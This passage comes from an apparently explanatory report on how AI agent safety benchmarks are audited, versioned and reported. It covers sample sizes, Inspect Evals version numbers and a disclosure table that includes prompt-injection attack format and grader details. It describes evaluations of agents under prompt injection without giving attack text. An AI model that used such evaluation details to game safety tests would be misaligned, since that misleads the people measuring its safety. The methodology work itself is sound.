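Widespread faults do the most damage to a combined result, and if the team rebuilt three of the ten benchmarks, it would have a good chance of including one with such a fault. Narrow faults are more likely to be missed, so each benchmark would still need its own audit. If the team rebuilt three different benchmarks every year, it would cover all ten in four years.

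The second team also needs enough cases to detect the fault's effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe rates of 10% and 15%, it would need about 680 independent cases in each version. At $100 per case, that would cost $136,000 for one model. Short prompt injection cases cost far less, and running the same cases in both versions would reduce the number needed. The months of work needed to build a second version may cost more than the runs. AgentDojo is a good place to start because it already exists in two versions, so testers would pay for little beyond the runs.

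### What to disclose with a score

Readers can't group related results unless they know which benchmarks share parts. Wang and colleagues say a safety score should come with an explanation of what it measures, how testers calculated it, and which models they tested. Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard with eight items, including the type of environment, the variation between runs, and checks on AI graders. The standard does not include lineage, versions, or the runtime.

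Climate research shows how hard it is to reconstruct this information later. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study by Boé, which found that models that shared even one major component, such as the ocean or the atmosphere, produced measurably more similar results. Boé had to use version numbers to judge whether two components were the same, although institutions probably don't number their versions consistently. Abramowitz and colleagues call for a formal requirement to document how each model is built.

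Version numbers are more useful when they follow a known rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the system in Inspect Evals, where each task has a version such as 3-A. The number increases when an update could affect scores, and the letter changes when an update affects only how the task is run. In February 2026, MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, moved from 3-A to 4-B within a week, and the time limit per sample rose to six minutes.

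In the institute's illustration, GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4. Version 4's longer time limit could explain some or all of the difference. A tester can check by running GPT-4o on version 4 or GPT-5 on version 3.

A useful disclosure for an agent safety score would cover at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Which earlier benchmarks, tasks and code the team used, and what it changed |
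| Versions | The exact versions of the benchmark, the tested model and the software |
| Runtime and scaffold | The software that ran the test, the agent's prompts and tools, and any limits on time, steps or memory |
| Attack format | The wording and placement of the attack, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker adapted to the agent |
| Grader | The rule or model that judged each run, what it could see, how it treated crashes and invalid answers, and whether a high score means safe or unsafe |

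The last detail would have settled the doubt about the AgentDojo scores that Li and colleagues report.

Testers should also publish the result of every case, labeled with its task template and attack wording, because readers can't calculate clustered standard errors from averages. If the wording has to stay secret so that developers can't train on it, testers can give each wording a code to show which cases use the same one.
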